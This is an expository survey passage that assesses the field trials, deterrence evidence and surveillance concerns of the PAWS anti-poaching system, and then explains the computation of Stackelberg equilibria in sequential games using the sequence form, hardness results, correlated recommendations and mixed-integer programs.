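| | All PAWS patrols | PAWS routes over new ground | Earlier patrols |
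|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (km) | 130 | 20 | 625 |
| Signs of people per km | 0.86 | 1.09 | 0.57 |
| Signs of animals per km | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.18 |

The PAWS patrols found 51% more signs of people per kilometre than earlier patrols, but Fang and colleagues do not consider this a fair comparison because the earlier patrols were surveying tigers. The figure for new ground is even weaker evidence, since it is based on about 22 signs and a single camp can leave several.

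The patrollers mostly followed the suggested routes, which they could not do in 2014. Patrol planners said that the routes PAWS gave the highest probability were close to the ones they would have drawn themselves. Having the software draw them could save planners work, but the similarity also suggests that it did not greatly change where patrols went.

### Two tests in Queen Elizabeth National Park

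The first Ugandan test of the forecasts lasted one month. Researchers picked two areas of about nine square kilometres each, where the model predicted several attacks and rangers had rarely gone. The rangers found an elephant that poachers had killed for its tusks, a roll of elephant snares, a cache of ten antelope snares and one active wire snare.

Gholami, Ford and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Predictive Models for Wildlife Poaching Activity through Controlled Field Test*, compare this with the monthly average in and around the same areas from 2003 to 2015. The rangers found snares three separate times, against an average of 0.73, and in 91% of the earlier months they had found them no more than twice. They recorded 25 signs of illegal activity of all kinds, against an average of 2.28, but 19 were traces of trespassers, such as litter and ashes.

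The test had no control group, so Xu and colleagues call its results inconclusive. The past average was low partly because rangers had rarely looked there. A month of patrols in any neglected part of the park might have found as much.

The second test ran for eight months and compared areas with one another. Rangers patrolled 27 squares of three by three kilometres. A square was high-risk if the model predicted snaring in at least five of its nine cells. The researchers did not tell the rangers which squares were high-risk.

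| | High-risk squares | Low-risk squares |
|---|---|---|
| Squares patrolled | 5 | 22 |
| Squares where rangers found snares | 2 | 3 |
| Snare finds | 15 | 4 |
| Distance walked (km) | 130 | 322 |
| Finds per km | 0.12 | 0.01 |

Rangers made about nine times as many finds per kilometre in the high-risk squares as in the low-risk ones. The rate for the whole park a year earlier was 0.04 finds per kilometre. But the result depends heavily on one square. Gholami and colleagues report an average of 3 finds per high-risk square with a standard deviation of 5.2. Only two of those squares had finds, so one must have had 12 and the other 3. Without the square that had 12, the high-risk squares would still average more finds than the low-risk ones, 0.75 against 0.18, but that average would be based on only three finds.

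### Three levels of risk in Murchison Falls and Srepok

Xu and colleagues then tested high-, medium- and low-risk areas in Murchison Falls and in Srepok, the Cambodian sanctuary. They chose only areas that rangers had rarely patrolled, and again kept the risk levels secret. The table shows the number of patrolled one-kilometre cells where rangers found poaching.

| Test | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
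|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, Nov–Dec 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, Jan–Mar 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
| Srepok, Dec 2018–Jan 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, Feb–Mar 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | none |

The forecast ranked the three groups correctly every time, and the differences were statistically significant in both parks. In Murchison Falls, where rangers found poaching in 38 cells over the five months, part of the difference may come from uneven searching. Rangers walked about 5 kilometres in each high-risk cell and 2 to 2.5 in each of the others. The high-risk group no longer ranks first when the results are adjusted for distance. Per 100 kilometres walked, rangers found poaching in 8.6 high-risk cells, 10.4 medium-risk cells and 5.2 low-risk cells. This adjustment understates the forecast's accuracy, because a cell counts once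 however many snares it holds and extra walking there adds little. The unadjusted counts probably overstate it, because they ignore the extra distance walked in high-risk cells.

Srepok gives the better evidence. In the first test there, rangers found poaching in 14 cells over 104 kilometres of patrol in high-risk areas, in 5 cells over 111 kilometres in medium-risk areas, and in none over 84 kilometres in low-risk areas, a difference that unequal effort cannot explain. However, the test covered only five blocks of nine square kilometres at each risk level, and one poacher's line of snares can run through several neighbouring cells.

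The most quoted result also comes from Srepok. In the first month, rangers removed over 1,000 snares, compared with the 200 to 300 they said they removed in an average month. The count covered the whole sanctuary and had no comparison group, and the sanctuary had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016. Rangers reported poaching in 32 cells that month, more than the 19 they recorded in the test blocks over two months, so some of the snares probably came from outside the test blocks. They also confiscated a firearm and a saw, but three groups of poachers got away.

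### Forecasts, routes or new ground?

*AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) divides PAWS into a model that predicts poaching, a game-theoretic planner that decides how much to patrol each cell, and a route planner that takes account of terrain. The tests in Uganda and Cambodia concern only the prediction model. In Srepok, for instance, rangers received only the coordinates of the centre of each block. The Malaysian patrols used the game-theoretic planner and the route planner together, so the effects of the two cannot be separated, and the patrols had no proper comparison.

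The field results therefore support the forecasts but provide little evidence about the game model. Xu and colleagues calculated the 30% average gain in snare detection they report from past records, and no field trial has compared the cautious plans with the ordinary ones.

Sending rangers to new ground could explain the results of the one-month test and perhaps how much rangers found in Srepok. It can't explain the differences between risk groups in Murchison Falls and Srepok, because all the areas tested there were unfamiliar to the rangers.

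None of the tests compared the forecast with the rangers' own judgement. In Murchison Falls, rangers who did not know the risk levels still put the most effort into the high-risk areas, which suggests they already knew roughly where to look. A fair comparison would include some areas chosen by rangers and others chosen by the model. An earlier trial at nine patrol posts in Queen Elizabeth, by Rob Critchlow and colleagues, came closer. According to Gholami and colleagues, its patrol areas were chosen to maximise the signs found per kilometre, and detections rose significantly.

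### Do patrols deter poachers?

Patrols are meant to do more than find snares. Rangers remove an estimated 10% of snares and seldom catch poachers. Rangers in Queen Elizabeth recorded 89,491 observations from 2010 to 2016. Of these, 2,063 concerned poaching, and only 111 were encounters with poachers, 54 of whom the rangers arrested or fined. If patrols reduce poaching much, it must be mainly by discouraging people from setting snares.

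Biologists have found little clear evidence of this. Xu, Perrault and colleagues, in *Game Theory on the Ground*, review the earlier studies:

- Anthony Dancer (2019) compared changes in patrolling with changes in finds per kilometre in four protected areas. More patrolling went with less snaring in only one, and the link was weak.
- Andrew Plumptre and colleagues (2014) found less poaching within 8 kilometres of ranger posts, but did not examine whether it fell when patrols increased.
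- Jennifer Moore and colleagues (2018) found that poaching in a Rwandan park was more likely to stop in cells that rangers visited often. They did not allow for how hard rangers were searching at the time.
- Two further studies, one of them on armed rangers and rhino poachers, found no clear effect.

Patrols are hard to evaluate because rangers both influence poaching and measure it. Suppose an area has 100 snares and rangers find 10 of them. The next year they patrol twice as much, poachers set only 60 snares, and the rangers find 12. Poaching has fallen by 40%, but the number of snares found has risen.

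Xu, Perrault and colleagues tried to separate the two effects with seven years of records from Murchison Falls and Queen Elizabeth. Their model gives the probability $p_i$ that rangers find poaching in cell *i* as

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = a_i + \beta\,(\text{current patrolling}) + \gamma\,(\text{past patrolling}),$$

where $a_i$ is the cell's own attractiveness to poachers, β measures how much better rangers detect snares when they walk more, and γ measures deterrence. In every version γ was negative. With current patrolling held fixed, one standard deviation more patrolling in one quarter lowered the odds of finding poaching in the next by 15% in Murchison Falls and 7% in Queen Elizabeth. Over a year the reduction was 26%.

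That is the best evidence so far that patrols deter poaching, but the paper gives no margins of error. Its yearly results for the two parks also agree almost exactly on all three coefficients. This is improbable for parks 500 kilometres apart with very different rates of detected poaching, so one park's records may have gone into both rows.

The same paper reports that past snare finds deter more than past patrolling does, with a 40% reduction in the odds over a year. The method may produce this effect, because each cell's attractiveness comes from the same seven years. A year with unusually many finds will therefore tend to be followed by a more ordinary one, even if no one was deterred. For example, if rangers found snares in a cell in only one of the seven years, the next year was bound to look like an improvement.

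Xu, Perrault and colleagues also conclude that poachers move to neighbouring areas. They found that rangers were more likely to find poaching in a cell if they had earlier found it in the cells around it. This could be because poachers move short distances, or because they prefer certain parts of a park. If poachers do move, that matters for the PAWS planner, which models each poacher as staying in one cell.

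### What a test of deterrence would need

A test would have to assign patrols to areas at random, so that rangers do not go where poaching is already rising or falling. People other than the patrols would also have to count snares, searching equally hard in every area before and after the patrols. Such counts are feasible. For the survey *The landscape configuration and lethality of snare poaching of sympatric guilds*, researchers recovered 674 snares by walking fixed lines through Murchison Falls.

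The snare count should include the land around the patrolled area. If snares fell from 100 to 60 inside the patrolled area but rose from 200 to 240 around it, the patrols would have moved poaching without reducing it. The test should also last at least a year, since poachers rarely meet rangers and need time to notice a change.

Even that would only test patrolling in general. Testing the game would require two groups of ranger posts that use the same forecast and walk the same distance, with one group following the randomised plan and the other its usual schedule. Any difference in the number of snares would then come from the plan.

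### PAWS inside SMART

In 2019, Xu and colleagues expected to build PAWS into SMART, the patrol-recording software, within a year. Mongabay's *Where to patrol next* (2020) reported that the latest SMART update included PAWS. SMART described it as a beta version, available for testing with SMART 7. The article also described a visit to the Rio Bravo reserve in Belize, where rangers and researchers checked some of the high-risk places on the PAWS map. They found bait set by hunters and evidence of illegal logging, though the rangers already knew some of the places. Poachers in the reserve use guns instead of snares, which was a new problem for a model that had worked well for snares.

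SMART calls PAWS a patrol planning application, but the functions it describes are for forecasting hotspots. Its description does not include the randomised routes that rangers walked in Malaysia.

SMART is merging with EarthRanger, a system for tracking animals and patrols in real time, into one product called SERCA. The two formed an alliance in October 2025, as WCS's *The SMART Partnership and EarthRanger Announce New Global Alliance to Transform Conservation* (2025) reported. According to Mongabay's *Flagship conservation platforms SMART and EarthRanger join forces in new tech partnership* (2026), 1,200 sites use SMART, and its developers will phase it out as they add its functions to EarthRanger. They expected to begin the rollout by the end of 2026.

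Mongabay's account of the merger does not mention PAWS, and it is unclear whether SERCA will include it or how many parks have used it. Through SMART, PAWS could reach at most the 1,200 sites, and many of those lack staff to analyse the data they already record. Rony García of the Wildlife Conservation Society in Guatemala told Mongabay that rangers collect a great deal of data but very few people study it.

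### Surveillance and harm to local people

Uganda's wildlife authority has made EarthRanger its main tool. *The tech inside Uganda's militarised conservation state* (Oluka, Schramski and Ngwenya, 2026) describes a network that began in Murchison Falls National Park in 2021 and now includes Queen Elizabeth National Park. The network combines animal collars, rangers' phones, hidden cameras and drones, which fly over Murchison Falls at least four times a day. The authority says it wins more than 80% of the court cases in which it uses EarthRanger evidence.

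Rosaleen Duffy, a professor at the University of Sheffield, objects that conservation groups often lack the training to keep such data secure. Armies and security services that work with these groups could use the data to watch civilians or suppress dissent. The concern is practical in Uganda, where a 2019 law made the wildlife authority a paramilitary body and soldiers are present in the national parks.

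Other objections concern how rangers treat people. Charles Oyaka, a 20-year-old from a village near Murchison Falls, says rangers arrested him in December 2025 while he was grazing cattle on family land and beat him at their post. A court released him for lack of evidence, and his father says he had to pay a bribe to get the release papers. Ben Okello, a local councillor, says arrests have risen since the surveillance began and brutality is among the biggest complaints. Taddeo Rusoke, a conservation scientist at Nkumba University, argues that militarised protection also draws money and attention away from working with communities.

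The authority replies that ivory poachers carry guns, so rangers need to be equipped to face them. Its spokesman, Bashir Hangi, says that soldiers in the parks act under the authority's command and that drones stay within park boundaries. Annet Tuheisomwe, who heads its prosecution unit, says only people committing crimes need to worry. That does not answer Oyaka's complaint, because he says he had committed no crime. Margaret Kasumba, who heads law enforcement, concedes the authority has not done enough to explain the technology to local people.

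Oluka and colleagues do not connect PAWS with any of these incidents, and its forecasts concern places, not named people. But the forecasts determine where armed rangers go, and one of their inputs is the distance to the nearest village. The planner gives rangers a point for each attack they stop and subtracts nothing for wrongly arresting someone or frightening a farmer. In the one-month test, most of the recorded successes were traces of people who had entered the park, such as litter, which do not show whether those people came to poach.

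The researchers have written less about fairness than about snares. Perrault and colleagues say that their partner organisations have handled fairness so far, but that questions about it are now arising in their own research. Xu, Perrault and colleagues partly answer the objection to adding ever more rangers. They argue that if finding snares deters poachers more than walking does, the same number of rangers could protect more animals by searching in better places. This argument depends on the weaker of their two deterrence results.

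Local hostility is also a problem for the patrols. Okello says many residents are threatening to block the access roads and stop selling food to anyone who works for the wildlife authority.

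## Why is commitment harder to compute in games with several moves?

PAWS plans a ranger's route before she leaves camp. On the way she may find fresh footprints and want to follow them, and a poacher who hears her coming may leave the area. Airport police need a plan for an attack in progress as well as a roster. In most models behind patrol software, each side chooses only once, so the models leave out these later decisions. Aradhye, Bošanský and Hlaváček (2021) point out in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibrium with Memory in Sequential Games* that many of the situations these models describe are sequential.

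A ranger who walks eight steps and learns nothing on the way has made one choice, which fits in one row of a payoff table, so a long route alone does not make a game sequential. If she can react to what she learns, a pure strategy must specify what she will do in every situation she might meet. With two options in each of 20 situations, she has about a million pure strategies, although the game tree contains only 40 of her actions.

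### The sequence form

The sequence form avoids this growth by describing a strategy through the player's own sequences of moves. Suppose a ranger starts along the river or the ridge. On the river she comes to a crossing, where she either finds footprints or does not, and then she searches the forest or walks on. One of her mixed strategies looks like this:

| The ranger's own sequence | Probability |
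|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.4 |
| River | 0.6 |
| River, then search after footprints | 0.45 |
| River, then walk on after footprints | 0.15 |
| River, then search after no footprints | 0.06 |
| River, then walk on after no footprints | 0.54 |

Each figure is a product of only the ranger's own probabilities. She takes the river 60% of the time and searches 75% of the time when she finds footprints there, which gives 0.45. The two figures for "after footprints" must add up to 0.6, and so must the two for "after no footprints". To recover the probability of a single move, she divides a sequence's figure by that of the sequence before it, as *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (2017) explains. For example, 0.45/0.6 = 75%.

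The probability of a particular course of events is the ranger's figure times the poacher's figure times the probability of any chance moves. If the ranger's figure is 0.45, the poacher uses the crossing half the time, and rain washes away one set of footprints in five, the ranger finds footprints and searches with probability 0.45 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.18.

Kroer (2022), in *Lecture Note 6*, shows why the sequence form helps. With ordinary move probabilities, the expected payoff contains products of unknown probabilities, such as 0.6 × 0.75, so it is not linear in the ranger's strategy. The sequence form replaces each product with one variable, which makes the payoff linear again. It needs one variable per action in the tree instead of one per complete plan. It also requires perfect recall, meaning that no player forgets what she knew or did. *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2018) credits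 the idea to Romanovskii in 1962 and von Stengel in 1996.

For zero-sum games, the sequence form leads to a single linear program. Let $r(\sigma)$ be the probability the leader gives to her sequence σ. For each follower information set *I*, a variable $v_I$ stands for the lowest payoff to which he can hold her from there on, weighted by the chance of getting there. The constraints are

$$v_I \;\le\; \sum_{\sigma} g(\sigma,a)\,r(\sigma) \;+\; \sum_{I' \text{ after } a} v_{I'} \qquad\text{for every action } a \text{ at } I,$$

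where $g(\sigma,a)$ is her payoff at the endings that follow her sequence σ and his last action *a*, multiplied by the probability of any chance moves. The program maximises the value at the start of the tree. Its size grows in proportion to the tree, so it runs in polynomial time. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) extends this to a stricter kind of equilibrium, which also asks for sensible play at positions that the players should never reach.

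The program works because the follower always picks the action that is worst for the leader, so she only has to maximize the lowest of several values. In a general-sum game he picks the action that is best for himself, and her payoff depends on which action he picks. She could solve one linear program for each of his complete plans, as in the multiple-LP method, but the number of plans can grow exponentially with the size of the game tree.

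### A threat that costs nothing if it works

Suppose the follower moves first and chooses *a* or *b*. The leader moves second, but she is still the leader because she commits to a strategy before play starts. If he chooses *a*, the game ends with payoffs of 4 for her and 1 for him. If he chooses *b*, she picks *c*, which gives each of them 2, or *d*, which gives each of them 0.

The standard way to solve such a tree is backward induction, which starts at the last decision and works back to the first. After *b*, the leader prefers *c*. The follower expects this, compares 2 with 1 and chooses *b*, so the leader gets 2.

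If she commits to *d* instead, *b* is worth nothing to him, so he chooses *a* and she gets 4. Playing *d* half the time is enough, because *b* is then worth 1 to him, the same as *a*, and under the tie rule he chooses *a*. If she plays *d* 51% of the time, he strictly prefers *a*. If he then chooses *b* by mistake, she expects 0.98, instead of the 0 she would get by always playing *d*.

Kroer's lecture notes model the Cuban missile crisis as a tree of the same kind. The United States can do nothing, which gives it 0 and the Soviet Union 2, or respond. After a response, the Soviet Union can compromise, which gives the United States 2 and itself 1, or start a nuclear war, which gives each side −1,000. Backward induction predicts a response and a compromise. But if the Soviet Union could bind itself to start a war after a response with a probability slightly above 0.2%, the United States would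 do better to do nothing. Even a threat this small is enough, but the binding matters because no government would want to carry it out.

### Why a position has no single value

Backward induction replaces each position with the payoffs that will follow from it. It fails here because the leader's best choice after *b* depends on her payoff from *a*. If *a* gave her 1 instead of 4, she would commit to *c* and get 2.

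Ling, Kolter and Fang (2022), in *Function Approximation for Solving Stackelberg Equilibrium in Large Perfect Information Games*, use an example in which the leader has to make a promise instead of a threat. The follower can leave or stay. If he stays, the leader chooses between an outcome that pays her 10 and him −1, and one that pays her −1 and him 1. Leaving pays her −2 and him *k*. To keep him in the game, she must promise him at least *k* on average:

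| What leaving pays the follower (*k*) | How often she picks the outcome she prefers | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100% | 10 |
| −0.5 | 75% | 7.25 |
| 0 | 50% | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.75 |
| 1 | 0% | −1 |

The position after he stays is the same in every row, but its value to her ranges from −1 to 10. Ling and colleagues show that describing this value adequately takes the whole curve, (9 − 11*k*)/2. In a zero-sum game, one number per position would be enough.

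An algorithm can solve some game trees exactly by keeping a curve for each position, which records the pairs of payoffs that the leader can bring about from there. *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (Letchford, 2013) describes this method, which Letchford and Conitzer published in 2010. The algorithm starts at the endings and works up the tree. Where the leader moves, she can mix the pairs available after each of her actions. Where the follower moves, the algorithm discards every pair that gives him less than he could secure by choosing differently.

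In the threat example, the payoff pairs available after *b* run along a line from 2 each to 0 each. The leader can hold the follower to 0 after *b*, so the pair after *a*, 4 for her and 1 for him, remains a candidate. Pairs after *b* remain candidates only if they give him at least 1. Of all the candidates, the pair after *a* is best for her. A second pass, from the start of the tree downwards, turns this pair into a strategy, including the threat needed to support it.

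### Which games are hard

The method needs a tree with two players who take turns, see every move and face no chance events. Letchford and Bošanský, Brânzei and colleagues (2015), in *Computation of Stackelberg Equilibria of Finite Sequential Games*, worked out what happens when one of these conditions fails:

| Game tree | Finding the leader's best mixed commitment |
|---|---|
| Two players take turns and see every move | Polynomial time |
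| The same, with chance moves | NP-hard, but a polynomial-time method gets as close as desired |
| Both players sometimes move at once | NP-hard |
| Some moves or facts are hidden | NP-hard |
| Players take turns and see every move, but there are two followers | NP-hard |

Hidden information combined with chance was already known to make commitment hard to compute, because a Bayesian game with many follower types is a game tree with both features. Surprisingly, chance moves alone are enough to make it hard. With two followers, the problem is hard even without chance moves, because the leader's own random choices can take their place.

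In a payoff table, the best commitment is easier to find than a Nash equilibrium. But in game trees with chance moves and no hidden information, finding the best commitment is NP-hard, while backward induction finds a Nash equilibrium in one pass through the tree.

### Choosing threats is like packing a knapsack

Letchford's proof for chance moves starts from the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a limit. The problem is NP-hard. Here is a small version with a limit of 7:

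| Item | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 7 |

In the corresponding game, the follower first decides whether to play. If he stays out, he loses 7 and the leader gets nothing. If he plays, chance picks one of the three items with equal probability, and he accepts or refuses it. If he accepts, he loses three times its weight and the leader gets three times its value. If he refuses, the leader gets nothing and chooses whether he still loses three times the item's weight or loses nothing.

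If she commits to penalizing him after a refusal, he is indifferent and accepts under the tie rule, but if there is any chance that he will escape the penalty, he refuses. She therefore has to threaten him fully on an item or not at all. The factor of three cancels the one-in-three chance, so his expected loss from playing is the total weight of the items on which she threatens him, and her expected gain is their total value. He plays only if that total weight is at most 7.

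Her best choice is to threaten him on A and B, which weigh 7 and earn her 9. Threatening him on C as well as either of them would make him stay out. With three items there are eight combinations to check, and each further item doubles the number. A fast method for finding the best commitment in such trees would also solve every knapsack problem. The chance move is essential because it makes threats on different branches add up in a single earlier decision.

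The knapsack problem also has good approximation algorithms, and Bošanský and colleagues adapt the standard one to trees with chance moves. They round the leader's payoffs to a grid and record, for each position and each rounded payoff, the highest payoff the follower can get while the leader gets that amount. They keep the follower's payoffs exact, because a tiny error could change his choice. Halving the permitted error multiplies the bound on the running time by eight. They found no such method for trees with simultaneous moves and conjecture that none exists.

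### Recommendations during play

The leader does better in the knapsack game if she can also send the follower recommendations as play proceeds. She always threatens him on C. When chance picks A, she privately recommends accepting two-thirds of the time and threatens to punish him if he refuses. The rest of the time, she recommends refusing and doesn't punish him. On average, he now loses 5 + 2 = 7 by playing, and she earns 7 + 8/3 = 9.67 instead of 9. The plan is easy to find because she can take the items in order of value per unit of weight and use a fraction of the last one.

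This solution is the Stackelberg extensive-form correlated equilibrium, or SEFCE. The follower receives each recommendation only when he reaches the decision it concerns. If he disobeys, the leader switches to whatever is worst for him. In a single-move game with one follower, recommendations cannot raise the leader's payoff. With several moves, they let her average over outcomes at his decisions as well as at her own, so the set of payoff pairs she can reach has no gaps.

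As a result, the problem can be solved in polynomial time for every two-player case in the table. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2024), in *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation*, credit Čermák and colleagues (2016) with the result for hidden information without chance moves. Bošanský and colleagues cite a proof that the problem becomes NP-hard again with three or more players.

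A ranger is unlikely to send a poacher private recommendations, but the SEFCE is still useful. Its value is an upper limit on what she can achieve without them, and algorithms for the hard cases use that limit.

### Special cases, and whether real patrols fit them

A game tree can be needlessly large because it repeats the same situation for each way of reaching it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two players who take turns removing one or two matches from a pile. With 50 matches there are about 20 billion ways to play but only about 100 situations, since all that matters is how many matches remain and whose turn it is. Similarly, many patrol routes lead to the same cell at the same hour.

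Merging identical situations turns the game tree into a graph. Letchford showed that the leader's best mixed commitment is then NP-hard to find if she must act the same way in a situation regardless of how play reached it. Aradhye and colleagues let her remember a little about the past, including whether the follower has disobeyed, and find the best commitment in polynomial time if there are no chance moves. Zhang and colleagues' method also handles chance moves, provided the leader can send recommendations. Both methods require the players to see every move.

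Zhang and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design*, allow some hidden information. In their model, the follower sees the state of the world and reports it, truthfully or not, and the leader acts on the reports. For example, a company might set a research group's pay and staffing based on the group's annual reports. The leader's best commitment can be found in polynomial time if the number of rounds is fixed, but if that number can grow, guaranteeing even slightly more than seven-eighths of the best payoff is NP-hard.

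The best commitment is also easier to compute when the follower is limited to a small enough set of simple strategies. In *Finite State Machines Play Extensive-Form Games*, Černý, Bošanský and An (2020) represent strategies as machines that move between a few states according to what they observe. A poacher who reacts only to his last sighting of a ranger would fit this description. In *Computing Quantal Stackelberg Equilibrium in Extensive-Form Games*, Černý and colleagues (2021) proved that computing the best commitment against a quantal follower, who can make mistakes, is also NP-hard in a game tree, although a polynomial-time approximation exists under some conditions.

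Real patrols fall outside most of these cases. Rangers and poachers rarely see each other, both move at the same time, and what each side notices depends on weather and luck. Zhang and Conitzer's model doesn't fit because its follower only reports, while a poacher acts. The case with simple follower strategies seems to fit best, since a poacher probably follows a few habits, but the defender would have to know which habits to include.

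Designers can also assume that the game is zero-sum, as they did for Boston's port and for PAWS. The single linear program then applies, and the remaining difficulty is the size of the game tree. A ranger who has five options at each of eight steps, and who may or may not find tracks before each step after the first, has about 10<sup>178</sup> plans. The sequence form reduces these to about 56 million variables, not counting the poacher's observations and actions.

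## How are games with several moves solved in advance?

The most direct method turns the game tree into a payoff table and solves one linear program for each of the follower's complete plans. Each program needs one constraint per plan to ensure that no other plan gives him a higher payoff. A follower with two options in each of ten situations has up to 1,024 plans, so the method may have to solve 1,024 programs with 1,024 constraints each.

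*Sequence-Form Algorithm for Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Bošanský and Čermák, 2015) presented the first exact method designed for such trees. On random games in which the follower had 4,000 plans, this method took about a quarter of a second, while the table method took more than 80 minutes.

### One program for the whole tree

Their method is a single mixed-integer linear program that uses the sequence form for both players. Here $r(\sigma)$ is the probability of the leader's sequence σ. The follower does not need to randomise, so a binary variable $q_a$ is 1 if his plan includes action *a* and 0 otherwise. He must choose exactly one action at each information set that his own earlier choices lead to.

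For each of his information sets *I*, the variable $v_I$ is the highest payoff he can get from there on, weighted by the probability that the leader's moves and chance events allow play to get there. For every action *a* at *I*,

$$v_I = s_a + \sum_{\sigma} g_F(\sigma,a)\,r(\sigma) + \sum_{I' \text{ after } a} v_{I'}, \qquad 0 \le s_a \le (1-q_a)\,M.$$

Here $g_F(\sigma,a)$ is his payoff at the endings that follow her sequence σ and his last action *a*, multiplied by the probability of any chance moves. The two sums add up to the value of *a* to him. The nonnegative slack variable $s_a$ is the amount by which *a* falls short of his best action. As in DOBSS, the large constant *M* lets the slack be positive only if he does not choose *a*, so any action he chooses must be a best response.

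In the threat example, the follower chooses *a*, which gives the leader 4 and the follower 1, or *b*, after which the leader chooses *c* (2 each) or *d* (0 each). The constraints are $v = s_a + 1$ and $v = s_b + 2r(c)$, where *v* is the follower's payoff, *r*(*c*) is the probability that the leader plays *c* after *b*, and the slacks $s_a$ and $s_b$ are nonnegative and equal zero for the move the follower chooses. If he chooses *a*, then *v* is 1, so *r*(*c*) can be at most 1/2, and the leader gets 4. If he chooses *b*, she gets 2*r*(*c*), which is at most 2. The program therefore selects *a*.

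Her expected payoff contains products of *r* and *q*, which are not linear. The program replaces them with a variable *p*(*z*) for each ending *z*:

$$0 \le p(z) \le r(\sigma_z), \qquad p(z) \le q(a_z), \qquad \sum_z C(z)\,p(z) = 1,$$

where $\sigma_z$ is her sequence leading to *z*, $a_z$ is his last action on the way and *C*(*z*) is the probability of the chance moves. If his plan does not lead to *z*, then *p*(*z*) is 0. Otherwise it can be as high as her own probability of playing towards *z*, and the last equation forces it to that limit. The objective is to maximise the sum of $C(z)\,p(z)\,U_L(z)$, where $U_L(z)$ is her payoff at *z*. Bošanský and Čermák print the last equation without *C*(*z*), which is correct only when there are no chance moves. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* includes it.

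The program grows in proportion to the size of the game tree and has one binary variable per follower sequence. Bošanský and Čermák tested it on a search game in which two patrol units try to catch an intruder crossing a small network. The intruder leaves tracks that the units may find, and can spend a turn erasing them. The table gives the time in seconds.

| Method | 4 steps | 5 steps | 6 steps |
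|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff table, multiple LPs | 89 | 7,764 | not solved |
| Payoff table, DOBSS | 122 | 3,067 | not solved |
| Sequence form, one LP per follower plan | 41 | 2,485 | not solved |
| Sequence form, single mixed-integer program | 19 | 676 | 22,847 |

The six-step game has 860,000 positions and took 6.3 hours to solve, although the intruder has only 470 plans. The program also solved random games with more than 10 million follower plans, in up to two days.

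Games closer to zero-sum took longer to solve. At 4,000 plans, the average time rose from 0.19 to 0.41 seconds as the correlation between the players' payoffs went from −0.2 to −0.8. This is a drawback for security games, where the two sides' interests usually conflict.

The best methods for Bayesian games speed up the search by discarding partial plans early. This works because, once the solver has fixed the responses of the common follower types, the remaining types can change the leader's payoff only in proportion to their probability. Bošanský and Čermák could not do the same in a game tree, where fixing some of the follower's moves puts no such limit on what the leader might still earn from the others, so their method needed a better upper bound on the leader's payoff.

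### Solving an easier game first

In a Stackelberg extensive-form correlated equilibrium (SEFCE), the leader sends the follower recommendations during play. The leader's payoff in this equilibrium is an upper bound on what it can get from commitment without such recommendations. *Using Correlated Strategies for Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Čermák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2016) uses the SEFCE to compute exact Stackelberg equilibria.

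A simplified version of their example shows how it works. The follower can leave, which gives the leader −1 and him 2, or stay and then choose left or right. The leader moves last, with these options:

| After his choice | Her first option (leader, follower) | Her second option (leader, follower) |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 4, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Right | 0, 1 | 1, 3 |

The follower gets 2 if he leaves, so he stays only if he expects at least 2. Half the time, the leader can recommend left and choose between her two options with equal probability, which gives her 2 and him 1. The rest of the time, she recommends right and takes her second option, which gives her 1 and him 3. He hears the recommendation only after he has stayed, so he decides based on his average payoff from staying, which is 2, the same as he gets from leaving. She earns 1.5 on average.

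He receives two different recommendations at the same information set, so this is not an ordinary commitment. The algorithm therefore solves the game twice more, once allowing only left and once allowing only right. If he must go left, she has to give him the full 2 and earns nothing. If he must go right, she earns 1, which is the answer to the original problem.

In a larger tree, the algorithm repeats this step wherever the recommendations conflict. It always works next on the restricted game with the highest upper bound. It stops when it finds a solution without conflicting recommendations whose payoff is at least as high as every remaining bound. That solution is optimal because no other way of fixing the follower's choices can give a higher payoff.

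To find the SEFCE, Čermák and colleagues extend Conitzer and Korzhyk's single linear program for games written as tables. Its variables give the probability of each pair of a leader sequence and a recommended follower sequence, but only for pairs that can affect each other's decisions. Further constraints ensure that the follower never gains by disobeying, given what the recommendations have revealed. In games with chance moves, another constraint stops the leader's moves from depending on chance events she has not seen. The result may then not be a true SEFCE, but it still gives an upper bound on the leader's Stackelberg payoff.

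They compared three variants with the 2015 program on 844 random games, in which the follower had between 300,000 and 3 million plans.

| Method | Games solved within 1 second | Slowest game |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 program | 2 | 2.5 hours |
| Fix one conflict at a time, with separate linear programs | 583 | 773 seconds |
| Fix one conflict at a time, with binary variables | 483 | 146 seconds |
| Fix all current conflicts at once, with binary variables | 529 | 57 seconds |

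The new method uses binary variables only where recommendations conflict, and many of these games had few conflicts. Its advantage was smaller in the six-step search game, where it took about three hours and the 2015 program took nearly twelve. The intruder has few sequences in that game, so the 2015 program needs few binary variables, while the new method's linear program grows with the square of the game tree's size.

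### Opening only part of the tree

Both methods write out the whole game tree before they start solving. Strategy generation avoids this for patrol rosters by adding a roster only when it would improve the defender's mixed strategy. In 2018, Černý, Bošanský and Kiekintveld applied the same test to game trees in *Incremental Strategy Generation for Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, but it often added nearly the whole tree. Payoffs appear only at the endings, so the test cannot measure a branch's value, or its usefulness as a threat, until the smaller game being solved includes that branch down to its endings.

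One solution is to replace each unopened part of the game tree with a simple stand-in called a gadget, in which the leader moves once and picks an ending. Suppose an unopened part has four endings, whose payoffs to the leader and the follower are (4, 1), (2, 3), (1, 2) and (0, 0). The third ending is unnecessary, because an equal mix of the first two also gives the follower 2 and gives the leader 3 instead of 1.

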